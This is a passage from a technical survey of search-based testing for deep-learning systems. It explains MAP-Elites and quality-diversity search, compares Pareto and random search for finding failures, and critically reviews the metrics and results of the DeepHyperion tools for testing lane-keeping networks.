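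The study compared four versions of the search, with 15 runs of each. Novelty combined with global competition produced the creatures that travelled farthest. Local competition covered the range of body types about as well as novelty alone, and came closest to the best known performance for each type. A typical run with local competition ended with a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and several quadrupeds, while the versions with global competition or fitness alone generally converged on one body plan. An engineer testing a car would usually accept less severe failures in exchange for more varied ones, because a road where the car leaves its lane by two metres is hardly more useful than one where it leaves by one.

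### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Local competition requires the algorithm to find each candidate's neighbours again in every generation, and the neighbours change as the population moves. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced these neighbourhoods with the fixed cells of a grid. The user chooses a fitness function and a few features, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and each cell holds at most one candidate, its elite. MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, works as follows:

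1. It generates a set number of random candidates, runs each one, and measures its fitness and features.
2. It puts each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the one with the best fitness.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, with the same probability for every filled cell, and makes a changed copy of the elite there by mutation, crossover or both.
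4. It runs the new candidate and measures its fitness and features.
5. If the matching cell is empty or its elite has worse fitness, the new candidate takes the cell. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time or the budget runs out.

The grid is both the archive and the population from which the algorithm breeds new solutions. Researchers call this type of method quality-diversity search, or illumination search, because it looks for a collection of varied solutions, each good for its kind.

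MAP-Elites cannot directly target a particular cell, because mutation changes a candidate's description, such as a road's control points, and the candidate's features only become known afterwards. A cell that is still empty when the search ends may be impossible to fill, or the search may have failed to fill it.

### Four roads on a small map

Suppose an engineer uses MAP-Elites to test a lane-keeping network in a lane 4 metres wide, with the fitness $f$ from earlier. Lower values are closer to failure, and a negative value means the car's centre left the lane. One axis of the map is the number of turns in the road (0–2, 3–5 or 6–8), and the other is the radius of its tightest curve (under 30 metres, 30–70 metres or over 70 metres). All nine cells are empty before the engineer tests the first of four roads.

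| Road | Turns | Tightest curve | Fitness | What MAP-Elites does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 m | 0.9 | Puts it in an empty cell |
| B | 4 | 55 m | 0.3 | Replaces A with it |
| C | 7 | 55 m | 1.2 | Puts it in an empty cell |
| D | 4 | 58 m | 0.6 | Discards it, because B is in the same cell and has better fitness |

The archive now contains B and C. A search for the single best road would have kept only B, and a search for the best two would have kept B and D, which have four turns each and almost the same tightest curve. Road C has the worst fitness of the four, so an ordinary search would discard it first.

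The car's centre stayed 1.2 metres inside the margin on C, so the road is not dangerous, but it has seven turns and the search can mutate it. If a small change tightened its sharpest curve to 50 metres and lowered the fitness to −0.1, the new road would replace C and become the first failure on the map. A search that held only B and D would have to add three turns to reach the same road, and every road along the way would need good enough fitness to be kept.

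### Why every filled cell has the same chance

B and C are equally likely to be the next parent, although B is much closer to failure. If the algorithm instead drew two roads at random, allowing the same one twice, and took the better, B would be the parent three times out of four. As the map filled up, the kinds of road that are hardest to drive would then produce a growing share of the new tests. Uniform selection prevents this, so the search keeps trying to improve cells where low fitness values are hard to reach.

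An elite in one cell can also lead to a good solution in another cell. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in one of their experiments, most had a parent nearby on the map, but the lines of descent crossed large parts of it. A search limited to one region could have missed some of these solutions. In early trials, they also tried favouring certain parents, such as elites next to empty cells, but found no improvement over uniform selection.

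Uniform selection is a drawback when each test takes minutes, because the search breeds from a cell in which the car drives perfectly as often as from one in which it nearly crashes.

Mouret and Clune described their results as preliminary. In one experiment, they evolved simulated soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, using a map of 128 × 128 cells whose axes were the share of cubes filled and the share made of a stiff, bone-like material. MAP-Elites filled far more of the map than a search for speed alone or an NSGA-II search for speed and diversity, but its fastest robots were not significantly faster than those from the other two searches. In the cells that each algorithm filled, MAP-Elites's robots were further from the best known speed, probably because it spread the same number of simulations over many more cells.

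Mouret and Clune also ran an experiment in which the number of trials was closer to what driving tests allow. They used a real arm made of flexible tubes and three motors, which was too complicated to simulate. The map had 64 cells for the horizontal position of the arm's tip, and the fitness was the tip's height. With 640 trials, MAP-Elites found high positions across the whole range. Random trials and a regular grid of 729 joint settings did badly where high positions were rare, although the data were too limited for reliable statistics. Even this small map needed ten trials per cell, whereas a ten-hour session of three-minute drives allows only 200 trials.

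### Voronoi cells and adaptive mutation

A grid becomes too large when it has many features. Ten intervals on each of six features make a million cells, and most would stay empty. CVT-MAP-Elites lets the user fix the number of cells instead. Before the search begins, it scatters random points over the feature space and groups them into, say, 1,000 clusters. Each candidate then belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest. These regions are called Voronoi cells, and CVT stands for centroidal Voronoi tessellation. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in MAP-Elites.

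CMA-ME changes how the search creates new candidates. It adapts CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and uses the most successful ones to adjust the distribution's centre, width and direction. CMA-ME ranks candidates by what they add to the archive. In its best-known form, those that fill an empty cell rank first, followed by those that improve most on an existing elite. When a batch adds nothing, the algorithm restarts from a randomly chosen elite. CMA-ME suits tests described by continuous numbers, such as speeds and positions, but it needs many evaluations to learn a useful distribution.

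### Finding failures in human-robot interaction

MAP-Elites was designed to find good robots, but it can find bad outcomes just as well if the fitness function rewards poor performance. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used it to test software for a robotic arm. A person uses a joystick to guide the arm towards a bottle. The software infers from the joystick movements which bottle the person wants and helps move the arm towards it.

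Each scenario specified the positions of two or three bottles on a table and five sideways errors, of up to 5 centimetres each, in the path of a simulated user. Fitness was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds, and longer times scored higher. One axis of the map was the distance between the user's bottle and the nearest other one. The other was either the total deviation of the user's path from a straight line or an estimate of how rationally the user was steering.

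Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and CMA-ES. Each method ran five times on each of three maps, with 10,000 scenarios per run. To compare them, they also sorted the scenarios from the other two methods into the maps afterwards. These are the average shares of cells filled:

| Map | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
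| Distance and deviation, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and deviation, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random search did badly because evenly distributed inputs do not give evenly distributed features. If a program places two bottles at random, the distance between them is usually close to the average, so cells for very small and very large distances are hard to fill. MAP-Elites can reach them in small steps from nearby cells.

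MAP-Elites also had the highest QD-score, the sum of the fitness of all elites on a map, because it filled more cells. Dividing the score by the number of filled cells on the second map gives an average time of 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites, 7.6 for CMA-ES and 6.4 for random search. CMA-ES found slightly more severe failures in fewer cells, as expected of an algorithm that ignores the map. The number of filled cells and the QD-score both favour MAP-Elites, because it is designed to fill cells with high-scoring candidates.

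The failures are better evidence that the method is useful. Some were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong bottle when the user steered erratically. But even with a nearly perfect user, the arm failed if one bottle stood directly behind the other, stopping at the first bottle and staying there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found a cause in the published code, which sharply reduced the estimated cost of reaching a bottle once the arm was close to it. As a result, the software overestimated the probability that the nearer bottle was the right one. When they removed that part of the cost function, the arm reached the correct bottle.

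The simulated user contributed to the failure because its commands weakened near each point on its path. A real person could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have had to work against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm with a joystick.

Neither axis of the map measured whether the bottles stood in a line. The map showed an unexpected group of failing cells, but the researchers had to replay elites from those cells to identify the bottles' alignment as the cause. They suggested adding alignment as an axis in a later search.

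### How an archive differs from a Pareto front

A Pareto front also contains several solutions, but they differ only in how they trade one objective against another. Suppose the engineer with the four roads wants low fitness and prefers gentle curves, because such roads are more realistic. A has the gentlest curve, B has the lowest fitness, and D lies between them on both. None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the front. B dominates C, because C's tightest curve has the same radius as B's and C's fitness is worse. The front therefore keeps three similar roads, each with four turns, and drops C, the only road with seven.

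The number of turns in a road is a feature, not an objective, because the engineer has no reason to prefer more or fewer. An archive can keep roads with different numbers of turns without ranking one kind above another.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, give a more general argument against using Pareto search to find varied failures. They assume that a scenario fails when its fitness values fall within certain limits, for example when a car passes too close to a pedestrian while driving too fast. With two fitness functions, the failing results form an area, but a Pareto front is at most a curve. They argue that the inputs that produce the front also have at least one dimension fewer than the set of all failing inputs. Even a perfect Pareto search would therefore cover only a thin slice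 of the region that engineers want to test.

This argument is about where the search ends, but a real search also simulates many scenarios on the way there. Any finite set of tests, including a random one, is a collection of points, so dimension alone does not determine which method covers failures better. The experiment by Sorokin and colleagues is stronger evidence because they counted every failure found during the search.

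### Random search against Pareto search

Sorokin and colleagues tested an industrial valet parking system, which parks a car without a driver while a pedestrian crosses its path. Each scenario had three inputs: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking. To find out where the failures were, they first simulated a regular grid of 15,625 scenarios. They then measured how well each search had covered the failing grid points $Z$ with the set $A$ of failures it had found:

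$$\text{CID}(A, Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \min_{x \in A} \lVert z - x \rVert$$

This value, the Coverage Inverted Distance, is the average distance from a failing grid point to the nearest failure in $A$, so lower is better. A search that finds 400 failures in one corner can score worse than one that finds 20 spread across the whole region.

They compared random search with NSGA-II; with OMOPSO, a Pareto search based on particle swarms; and with a version of NSGA-II that borrows two methods from DeepJanus, rewarding distance from archived tests and replacing weak candidates with random ones. Each search had 2,000 simulations and ran ten times. The oracle came in three versions, from loose to strict. These are the average CID values:

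| Search | Loose oracle | Medium oracle | Strict oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| NSGA-II with diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |

Random search had the best average under every oracle. Sorokin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three oracles on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Across both systems, random search was significantly better than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on valet parking with the strict oracle. The diversity methods reduced NSGA-II's disadvantage but did not remove it. In one run with the loose oracle, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found only 89, but those 89 covered much more of the failing region.

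### The case for multi-objective search

Pareto search can find failures sooner than random search. Sorokin and colleagues report that NSGA-II needed between 1.5 and 4.5 iterations on average to find its first failure in the valet parking system, depending on the oracle, while random search needed between 5 and 10. NSGA-II is therefore the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know whether a system can fail, or who wants one failure to debug.

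Failures were also fairly common in this experiment. They made up 3.6% of the valet parking grid with the loose oracle, 0.4% with the strict one, and between 18% and 27% of the digit grid. Random search can cover a failing region only if it samples that region often enough. At a failure rate of 0.4%, 2,000 random simulations find about eight failures, but a ten-hour session of 200 has a 45% chance of finding none. If one scenario in 100,000 failed, even 2,000 simulations would have only a 2% chance of finding a failure. The valet parking results are consistent with this. NSGA-II's average CID was about 3.2 times that of random search with the loose oracle, but only 1.6 times with the strict one.

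The measurement would be hard to repeat on a typical road generator, because a grid with 25 values for each of the nine directions that define a DeepJanus road would contain almost four trillion roads. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend CID for developing search algorithms, not as a general measure of test quality. They also did not investigate what caused the failures, so it is unclear whether the better-spread failures came from more faults.

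Studies that used simpler measures of diversity disagree. Sorokin and colleagues note that Ebadi and colleagues found more varied failures with a genetic algorithm than with random search when they tested Apollo, while Humeniuk and colleagues found that random tests were more varied than those from NSGA-II on a lane-keeping system.

Sorokin and Kerscher's *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* combines Pareto search with a classifier. The classifier, a support vector machine, learns the boundary between passing and failing tests and steers NSGA-II towards the failing side. In a preliminary evaluation on a valet parking system, this found more critical tests than random search, though finding more critical tests is a different goal from covering the whole failing region.

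Engineers sometimes want to know the trade-offs themselves. *TESTNAV* (2026) presents a search for combinations of input disturbances that greatly reduce a system's performance while changing the input as little as possible. In a case with many such trade-offs, Pareto search scored 0.704 for recovering the best ones, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search. This is compatible with Sorokin and colleagues' findings, because the goal here was to find the Pareto front.

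Their results are also not direct evidence for archives. They left out DeepHyperion, the road generator based on MAP-Elites, because it does not use Pareto optimisation, so the experiment does not show whether a feature map would have covered the valet parking failures better than random search did.

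## The first feature maps of driving failures, 2021

DeepHyperion, whose code Zohdinasab and colleagues published in May 2021, was the first tool to use MAP-Elites to test deep-learning systems. It uses the same road encoding and validity checks as DeepJanus, but it fills a feature map instead of looking for pairs of roads where the car fails on one and not the other. Each filled cell covers one combination of features and holds the road found there on which the car drove worst.

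MAP-Elites needs axes before it can run, but it includes no method for choosing them. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore proposed that people first describe a sample of tests in their own words, and that researchers then look for measurements that match the descriptions.

### How people described 440 roads

The four researchers served as the assessors. For a pilot, they generated 40 random roads and assessed 20 each, so that two people saw every road. A web application showed the road from above, with boxes for the car and cones for its field of view, and let them zoom in or move along the road. Assessors could create their own feature labels or reuse ones that others had created, and they gave the road a value for each label they used on a rating scale.

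After the pilot, the assessors met to agree on what the labels meant. They ignored differences of one step on the scale and discussed larger ones. Three features came out of this:

- Smoothness runs from sharp turns to gentle ones.
- Complexity runs from almost straight roads to roads with many turns.
- Orientation is the number of compass directions that a road covers.

They then generated 400 more roads, and each assessor rated 100 of them alone. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) reported in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a follow-up to the DeepHyperion study, that rating an image took up to a minute. The 480 ratings therefore took at most about eight hours of work, less than a single run of the search.

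In the pilot, the two assessors of each road gave ratings within one step of each other in 95.8% of cases for smoothness, 89.5% for orientation and 87.5% for complexity. One step is a generous margin on a five-step scale, since two people choosing values at random would agree this closely 52% of the time.

### A metric for each feature

A search needs metrics that a program can compute for every new road, so the researchers designed several for each feature, applied them to all 440 roads, and kept the one with the strongest Pearson correlation with the human ratings of that feature. This correlation is 1 or −1 when two quantities lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

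| Feature | Metric | How to compute it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Minimum radius | Radius of the smallest circle through any three consecutive points of the road | 0.58 |
| Complexity | Turn count | Number of places where the direction changes by more than 5° from one road segment to the next | 0.63 |
| Orientation | Direction coverage | Number of 10° sectors, out of 36, in which the road's segments point | 0.66 |

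If three successive points along a road are 5 metres apart and the road changes direction by 10° at the middle one, the circle through them has a radius of about 29 metres. A 20° change gives a radius of about 14 metres.

All three correlations are moderate, though far too strong to be due to chance. Squaring them shows that the metrics account for 34% to 44% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest must be human imprecision, since only one person rated each of the 400 later roads. The metrics also leave out things that people can see. A 6° kink and a hairpin bend each count as one turn. Minimum radius depends only on the sharpest bend, and one example road in the study is smooth apart from one very sharp turn. The raters had also designed the metrics, so outsiders might have agreed with the metrics less.

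The procedure can at least rule out a bad metric. For handwritten digits, the best measure of smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings, so the researchers dropped that feature.

In the follow-up, Zohdinasab and colleagues replaced minimum radius with maximum curvature, which is one divided by the minimum radius. Gently curving roads rarely cause trouble, but their radii vary widely, so they take up much of a radius axis. For example, the step from a radius of 50 metres to 100 covers 50 metres of that axis, while the step from 50 to 10 covers only 40. On a curvature axis, the first step covers 0.01 per metre and the second covers 0.08. The correlation barely changed, at −0.60.

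### Two features of the driving

The other two metrics describe how the car drove. The standard deviation of the steering angle is low if the car steers steadily and high if it keeps making large corrections. The mean lateral position is meant to describe the car's average position in its lane over the whole road.

Both behavioural axes come from Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*. They collected 126 metrics from studies of human drivers, many of whom were tired or distracted, and asked 63 people to rate videos of self-driving cars in a simulator. They then measured how well the metrics matched the ratings. The behavioural axes therefore also have some basis in human judgement, but the videos came from a different simulator. The ratings of the 440 roads do not cover these metrics.

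A program can calculate a road's turn count before simulation, but steering deviation and lateral position are known only after the drive. These two measures depend on the driving system as well as the road, so if an engineer retrains the network, the same road may move to another cell on a behavioural map, while its place on a structural map stays the same.

### From a measurement to a cell

DeepHyperion finds a road's cell by scaling each feature value $f_i$ and rounding down:

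$$x_i = \lfloor \alpha_i \cdot f_i \rfloor$$

The user sets $\alpha_i$ to the desired number of cells divided by the range expected for the feature. For example, dividing minimum radii from 0 to 100 metres into 25 cells gives an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and cells 4 metres wide. Roads with minimum radii of 50 and 51 metres both get index 12, so they compete if their indices for the other feature also match. A road with a minimum radius of 52 metres gets index 13 and doesn't compete with them.

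The map starts with no cells and grows as the search finds new values. If the first road lands in cell (2, 3), the map consists of that one cell. If the next lands in (5, 1), the map expands to cover indices 2 to 5 on one axis and 1 to 3 on the other, giving 12 cells, two of them filled.

The scale stays fixed during the search. Zohdinasab and colleagues considered adjusting it as new values appeared, but this would change which roads share a cell. The tool would have to store every road it had generated and repeat all the competitions after each adjustment, and the winners might be completely different.

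Maps from different runs end up with different sizes, so the tool rescales them afterwards for comparison:

$$x_i' = \left\lfloor GS \cdot \frac{f_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i} \right\rfloor$$

$GS$ is the desired number of cells along the axis, and $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the lowest and highest values of the feature on any of the maps in the comparison. On one published map, minimum radius runs from 12 to 109, so with 25 cells, a road with a minimum radius of 50 gets index 9. Because the most extreme roads generated by any tool set the limits, a single unusual road can widen every cell and lower every tool's count of filled cells.

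### Ten hours on each map

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a DAVE-2 lane-keeping network, which they had trained on 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour. DeepHyperion began each run by simulating 40 random roads. It chose 24 that were far apart on the map as its initial population, starting with a random one and adding the most different roads one by one. It then ran the usual MAP-Elites loop until ten hours had passed.

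They chose five pairs of features and ran the tool ten times on each pair. One pair was purely structural, one purely behavioural, and three were mixed. None of them included direction coverage, although it had the best correlation with human ratings. DeepJanus, the baseline, also had ten runs of ten hours. These are the average numbers of misbehaviours per run, counting repeats:

| Tool and axes | Misbehaviours |
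|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, turn count and steering deviation | 139.8 |
| DeepHyperion, turn count and minimum radius | 142.9 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and minimum radius | 161.3 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and steering deviation | 183.0 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and turn count | 213.0 |
| DeepJanus | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion's results varied from run to run, with standard deviations between 43 and 88, so the differences between its own rows may be due to chance. The gap between DeepHyperion and DeepJanus is much too large to be due to chance. An average of 213 failures in ten hours is one every 169 seconds, so a simulation probably took less than three minutes on average, even if nearly every road was a failure.

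To compare the variety of the failures, the researchers placed the roads from both tools on rescaled maps with up to 25 cells per axis and counted mapped misbehaviours, meaning cells that contain at least one failure. DeepHyperion had significantly more of them on all five maps. Its best result was on the map of the two behavioural features, where it averaged 53.4 against about 5 for DeepJanus. Nearly half of the 111.8 cells it filled on that map contained a failure. Over 80% of the map's 625 cells stayed empty, perhaps because some combinations of steering and lane position hardly ever occur.

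DeepHyperion's failures were also much more repetitive than DeepJanus's. On the behavioural map, DeepHyperion's 183 failures fell into 53.4 cells, or 3.4 per cell, while almost every DeepJanus failure had its own cell. This is expected, since DeepJanus's archive rejects near-duplicates. On the digit-recognition network, DeepHyperion likewise found more failing cells than DeepJanus and DLFuzz, a tool that alters image pixels.

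### How far apart the failures lie

Fifty failing cells could form one block or lie all over the map. The study therefore also measured misbehaviour sparseness, using the Manhattan distance between cells, which is the number of steps along one axis plus the number along the other. For each failing cell, it takes the distance to the furthest other failing cell, and then averages these distances over the set $MM$ of all failing cells:

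$$MS = \frac{1}{|MM|}\sum_{i \in MM} \max_{j \in MM} \text{dist}(i, j)$$

DeepHyperion scored highest on the behavioural map, with 10.14. Its failures were significantly more spread out than those of DeepJanus on four of the five maps. On the map of lateral position and turn count, the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

One distant failure can greatly increase this measure. For example, nine failing cells in a three-by-three block have a sparseness of 3.3. If the search finds one more failure 18 columns from the middle of the block, in the same row, the sparseness rises to 18.8, because the new cell is now the furthest failure from each of the other nine. The follow-up added a second measure, the average distance over all pairs of failing cells, which in this example rises only from 2 to 5.3.

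A tool can score well on sparseness even if it finds very few failures. Two failures in opposite corners of a map have the highest possible sparseness, and any further failure between them lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. Sparseness is therefore informative only together with the number of failing cells. In the 2021 comparison, DeepHyperion did better on both.

### A yardstick that favours the tool

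DeepHyperion searches for roads that fill the cells of a particular map, and the researchers counted how much of that same map each tool had filled. DeepJanus's search did not use the map's axes or aim to fill its cells, so its lower count doesn't show that DeepHyperion's failures come from more faults. A fairer test would compare the tools on features that neither had used in its search. For example, roads from a search over lateral position and steering deviation could be placed on a map of turn count and direction coverage.

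Zohdinasab and colleagues used the total number of misbehaviours, which doesn't depend on the map, to argue that the size of the cells had not biased their results. But DeepJanus reports only the pairs in its final archive and discards many of the roads it simulates. When the follow-up counted these discarded roads too, DeepJanus matched an improved version of DeepHyperion on two of three maps. The ratio of 213 to 5.2 therefore reflects what the two tools report much more than how often they make a car fail.

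The lane-keeping experiment also did not include random search, which Arcuri and Briand consider the minimum baseline. Without it, it is impossible to tell how many of the 140 to 213 failures would have turned up among random roads in the same ten hours.

Comparing the number of misbehaviours between maps is also unreliable. Turn count took only whole values from 0 to 8, so a map with turn count on one axis and 25 cells on the other has at most 225 cells, while the behavioural map has up to 625. Part of the behavioural map's lead in mapped misbehaviours may come from having more cells.

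These problems matter less when a third party compares several tools on the same map. In slides for a conference talk, Zohdinasab and colleagues suggested using feature maps to judge how thorough a test generator is, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) used them to compare the competing tools.

### The misbehaviour probability map

A feature map shows the worst road found in each cell, so a failure there may come from a single road among fifty harmless ones. To find where failures are common, Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated each cell's misbehaviour probability, which is the fraction of the roads the search generated there that caused failures.

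With few roads in a cell, this rate can be far from the true one. The study therefore marked a cell as a high-risk combination only if it met two conditions. Its rate had to be above 0.8, and the lower end of the rate's confidence interval had to be above 0.65. The interval is Wilson's, which works better for small samples and extreme rates than the simplest textbook formula. For $n$ roads with a failure rate of $\hat{p}$, its lower bound is

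$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval.

Suppose the search has generated five roads in a cell and the car failed on all of them. The rate is 1, and the formula simplifies to $5/(5 + 3.84)$, or about 0.57. The cell doesn't qualify, because a true failure rate of 60% could also produce five failures in a row. In another cell, the car failed on 18 of 20 roads. The rate is only 0.9, but the lower bound is about 0.70, so this cell qualifies. With 17 failures in 20, the bound would be 0.64, which is just too low. If the car fails on every road in a cell, the cell needs at least eight roads to qualify.

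The rule protects against small samples, but the interval is calculated as if the roads were independent draws. In DeepHyperion, many roads in a cell are slightly altered copies of the same parent. Eight failures among eight such copies may provide little more evidence than one, so the interval is too narrow.

The search's sample of roads in a cell is also biased, because it breeds new roads from the worst one found there so far, and the offspring that stay in the cell tend to resemble it. A rate of 0.9 means that 90% of the roads this search produced in the cell were failures. The rate would probably be lower for randomly chosen roads with the same feature values.

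The published maps combine several runs by averaging each cell's failure rate across the runs. This gives every run the same weight, however few roads it contributed. If one run generated a single road in a cell and it failed, and another generated ten of which two failed, the average is 0.6, although only three of the 11 roads failed.

### Which way lateral position runs

Zohdinasab and colleagues published probability maps for three of the five pairs of features. Two of the maps, both with mean lateral position on one axis, have a clear region of high failure probability. On the map with steering deviation as the other axis, this region contains drives in which the car was close to the lane margins and steered unsteadily. On the map with minimum radius, it contains drives close to the margins on roads with at least one very sharp turn.

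The study defines mean lateral position as the average distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, so a low value means good driving. But when the researchers interpret the map, they take low values to mean the opposite, that the car drove closer to the margins.

The maps only make sense if the axis, which runs from 140 to 199 without a unit, shows centimetres from the lane margin. These values fit a lane 4 metres wide, in which a perfectly centred car is 200 centimetres from the margin. A value of 199 is then an almost perfect drive and 140 a poor one, so failures should be concentrated at the low end, as they are on the maps. If the values were centimetres from the lane centre, the car would have been at least 1.4 metres off centre on average even in its best drives, which is implausible for a network that handles many of the roads well.

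The mistake is therefore probably in the definition rather than the interpretation. Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), still defines the metric as the distance from the lane centre. Anyone who reproduces the maps from the written definition will get them mirrored.

### A feature that resembles the fitness

With the reading that fits the maps, mean lateral position turns out to be very close to the fitness. Both start from the car's distance to the lane margin at each moment, $\frac{w}{2} - d(t)$. The fitness is the minimum of this distance over the drive, and the feature is its average:

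$$\text{MLP} = \operatorname*{mean}_t\left(\frac{w}{2} - d(t)\right)$$

A car can have a poor average distance from the lane margin without failing, for example by staying 1.4 metres from it throughout. It can also fail with a good average if it drives perfectly except for a brief departure. But leaving the lane itself lowers the average. Suppose a car keeps 1.9 metres from the margin for 90% of a drive, then leaves the lane and averages half a metre beyond the margin for the remaining 10%. Its average distance falls from 1.9 to 1.66 metres. On an axis from 1.40 to 1.99 metres with 25 cells, that moves the road by about ten cells.

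The link between low lateral position and failure is thus partly built into the metric. A car is likely to leave its lane on roads where it drives close to the edge, but knowing this adds little to what an engineer already had from the fitness. Steering deviation may have a weaker form of the same problem, since a car that is leaving its lane often steers hard to get back.

The follow-up's maps suggest that failure depends mostly on lateral position. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that drives with the same steering deviation could succeed or fail depending on their lateral position.

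The overlap also affects the count of 53.4 mapped misbehaviours. If the axis is in centimetres, each cell is less than 2.4 centimetres wide, so two failures on nearly identical roads can count as different because the car was on average 3 centimetres closer to the edge in one of them. Some of the variety on this map is therefore a difference in how badly the car drove. The steering axis distinguishes failures better because it can separate a car that drifts smoothly out of its lane from one that swerves from side to side before leaving it, and these two failures may well need different repairs.

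### No high-risk region for road shape alone

The third probability map, whose axes are turn count and minimum radius, has no region of high failure probability. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may better characterise the conditions that cause failures than structural ones. The comparison favours behavioural features, because one of them, lateral position, closely follows the fitness. It also covers only one pair of structural features, which does not include direction coverage.

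The search on this pair of axes found 142.9 failures per run, but among roads with the same number of turns and the same tightest bend, the car passed on some and failed on others. Something about the road that neither metric records must have made the difference, such as the order of the bends, whether they turned left or right, or the length of the straight before them.

A map of worst cases can look much clearer than a map of probabilities. The follow-up includes a small example map with four intervals for complexity and four for smoothness. On this map, the car gets into trouble on roads with sharp curves, however many turns they have. This is compatible with the lack of a high-risk region on the probability map, because a cell counts as a failure on a worst-case map if just one of its roads fails, but stands out on a probability map only if its failure rate is above 80%.

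A high-risk region on a structural map would be more valuable to an engineer than one on a behavioural map, which can only describe drives that have already taken place. The engineer could use the structural region to recognise a dangerous road from its plan, before any car has driven on it, and add similar roads to the training data. Structural axes also make unrealistic tests easier to discard, since an engineer can ignore every cell whose minimum radius is below what road-building guidelines allow. DeepHyperion, like DeepJanus, sets no such limit.

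## Better selection and search for chosen cells, 2022 to 2024

DeepHyperion selects parents uniformly, which wastes simulations because it mutates roads whose mutants never enter the map as often as roads whose mutants regularly do. Zohdinasab and colleagues changed this selection method in a 2022 journal follow-up and named the new version DeepHyperion-CS. Later tools from the same group look for many different failures in one cell that the engineer has chosen, instead of trying to cover the whole map.

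### Selecting parents by past success

CS stands for contribution score, the share of a road's selections as a parent in which its mutant entered the map. For a road $x$, the score is

$$CS(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{CC(x)}{SC(x)} & \text{if } SC(x) > 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $SC(x)$ is the number of times the search has selected the road and $CC(x)$ is the number of those selections that put a mutant on the map. A road with four selections and one success has a score of 1/4, or 0.25. A road that has not yet been a parent has a score of 1, which gives new roads an early chance.

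According to the study, the score is always above 0, but in the study's own example it falls from 1 to 0 after an unsuccessful selection and then rises to 0.5 after a successful one. The example works only if both counts start at zero, which gives 0/1 and then 1/2. If they started at one, the scores would be 1/2 and 2/3. Starting at zero makes the score unstable at first, because a single unlucky mutant puts a new road at the bottom of the ranking. Early in a search, most roads have been selected at most once, so most scores are exactly 0 or 1.

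Two settings reduce the effect. In the experiments, DeepHyperion-CS used the score for only half of its selections, on average, and selected uniformly the rest of the time. When it uses the score, only the order of the roads matters. With the study's setting, the top road is 1.5 times as likely to become the parent as a road in the middle of the ranking, and the bottom road is half as likely. Over all selections, these factors average 1.25 and 0.75, so the lowest-ranked road is still selected 60% as often as the highest-ranked.

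DeepHyperion-CS also gives every failure the same fitness, −0.1, whether the car's centre ends up 20 centimetres or two metres outside the lane. Once a cell contains a road that causes a failure, no later road can replace it, even one that causes a more extreme failure. If a road's mutants keep failing in cells that already contain failures, they don't raise its contribution score, and the search gradually turns to other parents.

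### Gains over uniform selection

The experiment used three pairs of features for driving and three for handwritten digits. Zohdinasab describes the two versions of the tool as identical except for how they select parents, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new rule. Each driving run lasted ten hours of simulated time. It began with 80 random roads, and the tool kept the 48 that were furthest apart on the map. The system under test was a DAVE-2 network trained on 20 roads.

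DeepHyperion-CS found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion on all three digit maps and two of the three driving maps. The driving results were as follows:

| Axes | Cells with a failure | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral position, steering deviation | More (medium effect) | No significant difference |
| Lateral position, turn count | More (large effect) | No significant difference |
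| Steering deviation, maximum curvature | No significant difference | More (medium effect) |

The two driving maps on which the new rule found more failing cells both have mean lateral position on one axis. Because this feature closely follows the fitness, some of the additional cells may differ only in how badly the car drove. On the only driving map without this feature, the new rule filled more cells but did not significantly increase the number with failures.

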